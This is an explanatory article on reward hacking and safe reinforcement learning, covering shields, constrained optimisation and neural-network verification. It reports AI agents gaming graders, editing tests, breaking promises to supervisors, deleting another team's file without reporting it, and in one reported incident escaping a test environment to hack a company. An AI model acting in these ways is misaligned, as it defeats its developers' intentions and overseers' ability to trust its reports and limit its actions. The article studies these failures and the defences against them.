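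*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers fear. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the agent before further training. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its repaired rewards avoid hacking in this weaker sense.

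In the cleaning robot example, correlation between the proxy and the true reward is not enough to make the proxy safe to optimise. A reference policy that always cleans never covers the camera, so the two rewards agree in all its data. Optimising the proxy still reduces the true return from 8.18 to 0.

### What changes with a network

Nobody can solve a realistic task exactly, so developers usually find exploits by watching trained agents. One robot learned to place itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp, so the reward model wrongly rewarded it. In the HalfCheetah simulator, a better optimiser found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulation.

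An exploit can also appear suddenly as an agent improves. Suppose covering the camera takes some skill, and an attempt succeeds with probability q. Covering then has a proxy return of 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q), which is higher than the return from cleaning only if q is above 0.5.

| Chance that covering works | Best policy for the proxy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Clean | 8.18 | 8.18 |
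| 49% | Clean | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| 51% | Cover | 8.21 | 0 |
| 100% | Cover | 9 | 0 |

Between 49% and 51%, the proxy return hardly changes but the true return collapses. An assessor who tested only the weaker robot would have seen nothing wrong.

Alexander Pan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with trained networks in 2022. They wrote faulty proxy rewards for several environments and, according to Skalse and colleagues, found reward hacking in five of nine settings. The proxy and true returns could rise together at first, until the true return suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. Good results from a weaker agent are therefore poor evidence that a stronger agent with the same reward will also do well.

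Language models learn such exploits too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models in four games with built-in loopholes, including a flawed metric, a way to tamper with the reward and a task in which the model evaluates itself. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

### Is reward the agent's goal?

Dynamic programming compares all actions by the reward they lead to, so reward is an exact solver's goal by construction. A trained policy, however, may contain nothing that corresponds to reward. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only determines how strongly and in which direction the weights change. The policy network does not normally take reward as an input, so the agent will act as before if a developer switches the reward off after training.

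Turner argued in 2022 that reward therefore shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, which may be a simple habit. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level even though its reward was for the coin. The update also depends on what the agent has tried. If the cleaning robot never covers its camera during training, it is never rewarded for doing so, although an exact solver would choose that action immediately. The argument is weaker for DQN, which estimates future rewards and acts on those estimates.

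According to the opposing argument, reward need not become a goal, but training on many tasks tends to make it one. A developer may train a language model on thousands of tasks, each with its own grader (the program or model that scores the answers). Working out what the grader checks and doing it helps with nearly all of these tasks, while a habit such as testing for empty inputs helps with only some. A language model can also draw on human text about graders and training, which an Atari agent can't.

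Training on more varied tasks can make the grader strategy more common than the habits suited to each task. Suppose a strategy's weight doubles whenever it earns a reward, and the grader strategy starts out 10,000 times rarer than each habit. After 20 updates on one task, both the grader strategy and that task's habit have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 10,000 times as common. If the 20 updates are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit doubles only twice while the grader strategy doubles 20 times, making it about 26 times as common as each habit. This assumes that both earn the same reward and that practice of the grader strategy on one task carries over fully to the others.

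The blog post *Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this kind. In this model, when reward-seeking reasoning is rarer at the start, training has to be more varied for it to dominate. The boundary of the region where it dominates is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

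But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would all lead to high scores in training, and that nothing singles it out among them. An agent that tries to do what its developers intend also gets full reward whenever the grader is right. The reward-seeker has an advantage only when the grader is wrong, so errors in the reward affect which motive training selects as well as which actions it rewards.

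### Four checkpoints of one training run

A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created conflicts between the grader's rewards and the developers' intentions (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

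The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, rather than stating the conflict in the prompt, which a capable model may recognise as a test. One copy of the model got documents stating that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotes in code and that users prefer single quotes. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only these preferences, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

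The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert both rates to log-odds before comparing them, so that changes near 0% or 100% still show up. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. An earlier design, which described only one party, failed. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law.

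The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. It identified the right party in nearly all cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then made 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some tests but small or uncertain in others, including one with realistic programming exercises.

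Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty |
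|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken the promise about as often before any fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Fine-tuning on them showed that its honesty depended heavily on what the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

The researchers also tested whether learning to cheat has the same effect, using two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Training is the main difference between each cheating model and its original, so this is the best evidence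 that rewarding exploits increases reward-seeking.

The o3 result comes from one training run, and the checkpoints differ from the released model, which had safety training. Most of the tests were short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could just mean that the documents were unsuitable.

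That problem affects the first replication attempt. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Together, the results partly support both sides. Reward can come to strongly guide a model's behaviour, but training by reward does not always have this effect, or at least the method does not always detect it.

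### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, undermining the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

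The tracker covers 20 models. The next table combines its figures with figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
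| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training for leading models, so the wide range in cheating rates suggests that the method does not inevitably produce a high rate. The table can't show what keeps the rate low, because the models differ in size, data, graders and safety training, and Gray Swan tested finished products. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that capability alone does not explain cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute attributes much of it to specific training techniques, including alignment training.

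Cheating rates also depend on the test. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs on AISI's cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, with 475 runs per model. Both models are older than those in the table, so we can't tell from these figures whether the newer models improved or the tasks were harder.

A model's rate of cheating can change a great deal even when its weights stay the same. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, although such an instruction increased cheating in four models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2%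 of the others. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore greatly underestimate cheating by agents working in teams.

Some cheating also escapes detection. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can be unreliable, and builds detectable loopholes into the tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses them. Asking the model whether it cheated is not a good substitute, because in experiments by AISI, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

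A cheating rate is also weak evidence about motives. A model may cheat often because it has learned one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to please graders. A model that does seek reward may behave perfectly in a safety test it recognises, because that grader rewards good behaviour. The rate also doesn't measure severity. Deleting a cache file counts the same as an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

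To measure the effect of a training method, an assessor needs to compare versions of one model that differ only in that training, using the same prompts and tools. Outsiders can do this for Olmo 3 because its developers published the checkpoints, but doing it for o3 took a collaboration with OpenAI.

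## Constraints, shields and formal verification

Designers can keep an agent safe without relying on the reward. They can limit the average harm it causes, replace its dangerous actions while it runs, or prove before deployment that it never chooses a dangerous action. These methods give exact guarantees for small tasks with known transition probabilities.

### What a known finite task allows

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d to the usual model. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below d. Linear programming solves this exactly in a finite task. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these numbers, and the transition probabilities add one linear equation per state. The best policy takes action a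 in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a).

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, with an average reward of 10 and a 5% chance of a collision, or a long route, with a reward of 6 and no risk. If the average collision rate may not exceed 1%, the best policy takes the short route 20% of the time. It earns 6.8 on average and collides in 1% of runs. But the limit holds only on average, and the robot still takes a 5% risk in one run out of five.

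Model checking computes the exact probability that a policy ever reaches an unsafe state. Suppose a robot walks along a path beside a pond. From the path it reaches the goal 90% of the time and slips to the edge 10% of the time. From the edge it gets back to the path 80% of the time and falls in 20% of the time. The probabilities of eventually falling in satisfy

p(path) = 0.1 × p(edge)

p(edge) = 0.2 + 0.8 × p(path)

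which gives about 2.2% from the path. There is no discount, so a late fall counts as much as an early one. As Goodall and Belardinelli explain in *RECREG* (2026), the same calculation covers rules that depend on the past, such as "surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". A small automaton counts the steps, and its state becomes part of the task's state. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of combined states.

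A shield uses these probabilities while the agent runs. Before each action, it computes the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the safest available backup policy. If the risk is too high, the backup policy acts instead. Suppose the robot at the pond could also crawl away from the edge, with a 2% chance of falling in. Suppose it could also take a completely safe detour from the path to the goal. With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows the usual path, whose risk is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, but makes the robot crawl whenever it is at the edge. The total probability of falling in drops from 2.2% to 0.22%, which is slightly above 0.2% because the robot can slip more than once.

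### Constraints for deep agents

A deep agent has too many states for the linear program, so most methods turn the limit into a price λ. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

and the algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. PPO-Lagrangian does this with ordinary PPO updates.

This can be unstable. In the delivery robot example, taking the short route changes the objective by 4 − 0.05λ, so the best policy always takes the short route when λ is below 80 and never does when λ is above 80. The policy can therefore swing between too risky and too cautious, and only its average over training is near the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that oscillations near the limit made it hard for most of the algorithms it compares to find a consistently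 safe policy. Some methods reduce the swings by adjusting λ with the kind of controller that engineers use to hold a temperature steady.

If λ starts at zero, the agent also has to exceed the limit before λ can rise. A robot that always takes the short route exceeds it by 0.04 collisions per run. If each round of training raises λ by ten times the excess, λ takes 200 rounds to reach 80, and during those rounds the robot collides five times as often as the limit allows.

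Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. It searches a trust region like TRPO's for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no such policy exists, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. Its guarantee for the cost is as loose as its guarantee for the reward, so it doesn't rule out an update that results in a cost far above the limit.

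Recovery steps can also trap the agent. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with a cost limit of zero, in which the agent can enter a second state where one action safely earns a reward and another may cause harm. As long as the agent sometimes picks the risky action, entering the state increases the cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. If the agent enters half the time at the start of training, it can never earn more than half of the best safe return.

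Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to learn the safe action first. In finite MDPs, they prove that the exact version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward available at that cost. For the neural-network version, they prove only that a small enough step reduces the cost, and does not lower the reward if the two goals don't conflict. They also assume that training happens where violations do no harm.

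### What benchmarks count as safe

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with 500 million training steps per run. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

They call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. In some tasks, each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, so a policy can exceed the limit for 24 steps in every episode and still count as safe. A policy that exceeds it for 100 steps in every fifth episode and never in the others also counts as safe, because its average cost is 20. Wagner and colleagues accept such limits for wear or battery use, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

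The limit also applies to the finished policy, and agents often break rules while learning. In the island gridworld, for example, they entered the water over 100 times.

Constrained methods can also meet a safety limit without accomplishing the task. Goodall and Belardinelli tested PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on a small bridge-crossing task where at least 95% of episodes had to be safe. At the end of training, the three methods were safe in 94% to 98% of episodes but earned no reward. Their own shielded agent was safe in 99.8% of episodes and earned almost the maximum reward.

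### Shields when the transitions are unknown

That agent, RECREG, trains one policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Each step has a risk budget, and the budgets for the whole run add up to at most ε. If the shield checks these risks correctly and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ε, whatever actions the reward-maximising policy proposes. How accurately the shield can check the risks depends on the information it has.

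| Version | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, tabular | Known transition probabilities | From the first step of training |
| Model-based, tabular | Transition counts | With high probability, after enough visits to every state-action pair |
| Model-free, tabular | A learned table of risks | In the limit, once the table has converged |
| Deep | A learned world model | Only if the model is accurate enough and the budgets add up to ε |

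The versions without known transitions also assume that danger becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps, as when a car is too close to an obstacle to stop. With 100 states, four actions, a ten-step horizon, an allowed error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the formula in the proof gives a requirement of about 160 million visits to every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones. Exploration can be safe from the first step only if designers know the dangers in advance.

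RECREG also trains the reward-seeking policy to stop proposing blocked actions by assigning them a value of zero. This is the opposite of safe interruptibility, where the agent should learn nothing from being overridden. Without this correction, the policy may keep proposing a dangerous action with a high reward, and the agent depends on the shield to block it every time.

The exact version met its safety requirement in three of four tabular tasks. In the fourth, it reached 95.1% instead of 96%, which is within the margin of error. An older safe-exploration method, which suppresses actions that seem to lead towards unsafe states, was far less consistent. It was safe in every episode of one task but in only 9% of episodes in another.

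Before each action, the deep version uses Dreamer's world model to simulate 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps, and the backup policy takes over if the estimated risk is above 1%. The next table gives violations per 10,000 steps, with the return in brackets. All four agents use Dreamer, and AMBS is an earlier shield of the same kind.

| Task | No constraint | Lagrangian | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
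| Point robot, easier course | 562 (22.2) | 111 (19.1) | 38 (16.7) | 50 (17.3) |
| Point robot, harder course | 1,880 (20.6) | 337 (12.7) | 126 (6.4) | 213 (7.9) |
| Car robot | 836 (17.4) | 444 (11.2) | 55 (7.3) | 37 (7.6) |
| Seaquest, avoid hits and manage oxygen | 5.3 (2,440) | 9.8 (706) | 4.2 (2,350) | 4.4 (3,140) |
| Seaquest, surface within 30 steps | 17.9 (2,440) | 1.9 (580) | 2.0 (2,480) | 2.5 (2,700) |

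In the robot tasks, RECREG reduced violations by a factor of 9 to 23 but lost 22% to 62% of the return. Even on the easier course, it averaged about five violations per run of 1,000 steps. On Seaquest, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had 17 to 26 violations per 10,000 steps, mostly more than the unconstrained agent. Neither method uses Dreamer, which may explain part of the difference.

The deep agent does not meet the conditions of the tabular theorem. Its risk budget is 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, so the theorem would give no useful bound even if the world model were perfect. For every state and action, the model would also have to put at most 0.03% of the probability on the wrong next states. The proof's general formula requires more than 100,000 simulated futures per decision, and the agent uses 512, although fewer than 100,000 are enough when none ends in a violation.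 The shield is a useful safety measure, but its measured violation rate is better evidence of its safety than the theorem.

### Keeping new training inside a safe region

Even with a perfect shield, the network behind it can become unsafe during further training. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts the network's weights instead. It starts from a policy that is safe on an old task and computes a range for each weight. Any network whose weights all stay within these ranges still chooses a safe action in every state of the old task where an unsafe one exists. During training on a new task, the method moves any weight that has left its range back into it after every update.

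The certificate relies on the safe actions having enough total probability that the most probable action must be safe. For example, if a state has three safe actions whose probabilities add up to more than 75%, at least one of them has a probability above 25%. All the unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so none of them can be the most probable.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds with known unsafe actions. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes in the ice, whose positions change in the new task. After ordinary PPO training on the new task, only 10% of agents still avoided the holes in the old lake, and none reached its goal. With a penalty for changing weights that had mattered before, 60% avoided the holes and 30% reached the goal. With SafeAdapt, all avoided the holes and 90% reached the goal. All three methods solved the new task on a 4 by 4 grid,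 but SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on an 8 by 8 grid.

This restores some of the locality of a table, because new training can't undo safe choices on the old task. However, the guarantee requires a program to label every unsafe action in advance and the agent to always take its most probable action. It also covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into holes in the new one.

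### Verifying a single decision

Model checking needs a list of states, which an agent with a camera or a distance sensor doesn't have. Verification tools can examine the policy's neural network instead. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) define step-wise verification by a network, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y. The policy passes if no input in X produces an output in Y.

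In one example, a robot chooses between forward, left and right with an obstacle directly ahead. The set X contains every sensor reading that noise could produce in this situation. The policy is safe if, for every reading in X, left or right scores higher than forward.

Bound propagation computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose the obstacle is 0.5 metres away and the sensor can be off by up to 0.1 metres. A hidden unit outputs h = max(x, 0), where x is the measured distance. "Forward" scores 2h, "left" scores h + 0.75 and "right" scores 0.

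| Distance reading | Forward | Left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.15 to 1.35 | Undecided |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.15 to 1.25 | Safe |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.25 to 1.35 | Safe |

In the first row, left has the higher score at every reading, but the ranges of the two scores overlap because the method computes them separately and ignores that both depend on the same h. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter bounds and completes the proof. But for a robot with 20 sensor readings, splitting each range in two just once produces about a million boxes to check.

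An exact answer can take just as much computation. Each hidden unit of this kind is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern the network is linear, so a linear program can search for an unsafe input. But 300 units have up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard. Such units can reproduce logical operations, so a network can encode any logical formula in a way that makes finding an unsafe input equivalent to finding values that make the formula true. No known algorithm solves all such problems in less than exponential time, although good tools avoid most of the computation in many practical cases.

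The size of network these tools can verify depends on the rule being checked and the range of inputs. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks each have five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. The actor of the table-tennis robot Ace has about 350 times as many weights as one of these networks. Tools have since verified image classifiers with millions of weights, but only for small changes to individual images.

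Some tools map all the unsafe inputs in a region instead of looking for just one, which shows developers where to retrain. On another collision-avoidance network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. On a simulated moon lander, the fast methods found only about three quarters of the unsafe region.

### From single decisions to whole runs

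A small risk per decision adds up over a run. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of a dangerous action at every step, its chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

To bring this below 1%, the risk per step has to fall to about 0.001%. Real failures are rarely independent, so the true figure may be higher or lower.

Even a policy that provably never breaks a step-wise rule can cause an accident. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. A verifier proves that the network brakes fully whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres. If the car starts braking only at that distance, it obeys the rule but still hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

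Multi-step verification would find this error because it examines the policy and the environment together. It starts from a set of possible states, computes a range for the policy's actions, then a range for the next states, and repeats. It needs a model of the dynamics because the network doesn't specify how quickly the car slows down. On a wet road where braking is half as strong, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a proof for a dry road no longer applies.

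The ranges also tend to widen at each step. If each step made them 10% wider than necessary, they would be 117 times too wide after 50 steps. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so there is no agreed record for the longest horizon verified.

A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited horizon without following each run. For the car, it could be

B = distance to the obstacle − speed² / 16

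The second term is the stopping distance on a dry road. Under full braking, both terms shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A controller that brakes fully before B falls below zero therefore never hits a stationary obstacle. On the wet road, B falls even during full braking, so the certificate is invalid. A Lyapunov function, a related certificate for stability, is a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its intended state.

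For complicated systems, researchers train a second network as the certificate. A verifier must then prove that this network meets the certificate's conditions in every relevant state, so part of the original verification problem remains. If the certificate also overrides the policy at run time, it works as a shield, and the policy can be of any size.

### Hazard analysis for learned policies

All these methods need a definition of "unsafe", which hazard analysis helps engineers write. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts first list the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards that lead to them. They then consider how each control action could cause a hazard if it is taken, is not taken, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough.

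The original method examines a system's components, but a neural policy has no separate component for avoiding obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divide the mission into phases and test the policy in each one under disturbances such as wind and sensor noise.

They tried this on a simulated delivery drone trained with PPO. When it had to avoid a single tree, it succeeded in every test without wind, in 95% at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded in only 90% of tests without wind. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of the same size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

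The evidence for that limit is thin. With 20 flights per condition, a 95% success rate means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the single tree than the required 0.25 metres, although it never crashed in those tests. The analysis was still useful because it revealed both this violation and the sensitivity to wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every hazard.

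### Which methods work for language-model agents

A language-model agent runs commands, edits files and browses the web, so its environment includes other people's software and decisions. This rules out most of the exact methods.

| Method | Use for a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | Usable in training, but a learned model often has to estimate the cost |
| Shield with fixed rules | Usable for any action that a program can check |
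| Shield that predicts consequences | Needs an accurate model of the agent's environment |
| Certified range of weights | Not usable, because nobody can list all the states with unsafe actions |
| Network verification | Not yet practical |
| Barrier certificate | Only for a part of the environment with known dynamics |
| Hazard analysis | Usable, without a guarantee |

In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues used a Lagrangian method to train a language model, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. The limit on harm holds only on average, and only as far as the harm model is accurate.

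Fixed rules give a stronger guarantee within a narrower scope. If a program outside the model refuses every command to delete files in a shared folder, the agent can't delete them with such a command, whatever its weights are. But the rule has to cover every other way of deleting the files, including a script that the agent writes. A program also can't easily check a rule such as "do not mislead the customer".

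Verifying the model itself is difficult for several reasons. Marzari and colleagues explain that attention in transformers breaks the piecewise-linear structure that many verification tools rely on, and that transformers respond to histories of varying length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, and a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of a request.

### Why learned safety may not carry over to new tasks

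Without a proof or a reliable shield, developers have to hope that safe behaviour learned on some tasks carries over to others. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety is harder to carry over than the ability to do the tasks. If a drone's target moves slightly, the direct route changes only slightly, but the best route around a forbidden area may switch from one side to the other.

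They prove a version of this for linear systems with quadratic costs, where "safe" means robust to the worst disturbance of limited size. They compare how strongly the best controller can change when the task changes, with and without the safety requirement. Under certain conditions, the ratio of the two is at least

a³ / ( ‖A‖ (2 + 4 ‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖) )

‖A‖ measures how strongly the current state affects the next one, ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly actions are penalized. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how A, B and R⁻¹ align. If a, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the bound is 1/(6‖A‖), which is about 17 at ‖A‖ = 0.01. Once ‖A‖ exceeds one sixth, the bound falls below 1 and no longer shows that safety makes the problem harder. In simulations, however, the ratio was consistently above 1.

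Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and measured how much the agents' actions differed from the teacher's. The language-model agent, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, learned from GPT-5.2 how to manage customer records.

| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, teacher ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
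| Drone, teacher avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Drone, teacher handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model, teacher ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model's error grew by 7% on new tasks with the teacher that ignored safety and by 57% with the safe teacher. The model is tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a larger error does not necessarily mean more unsafe actions. But both language-model agents copied their teachers about equally well on the training tasks, so an assessor who tested only those tasks would have missed the difference.
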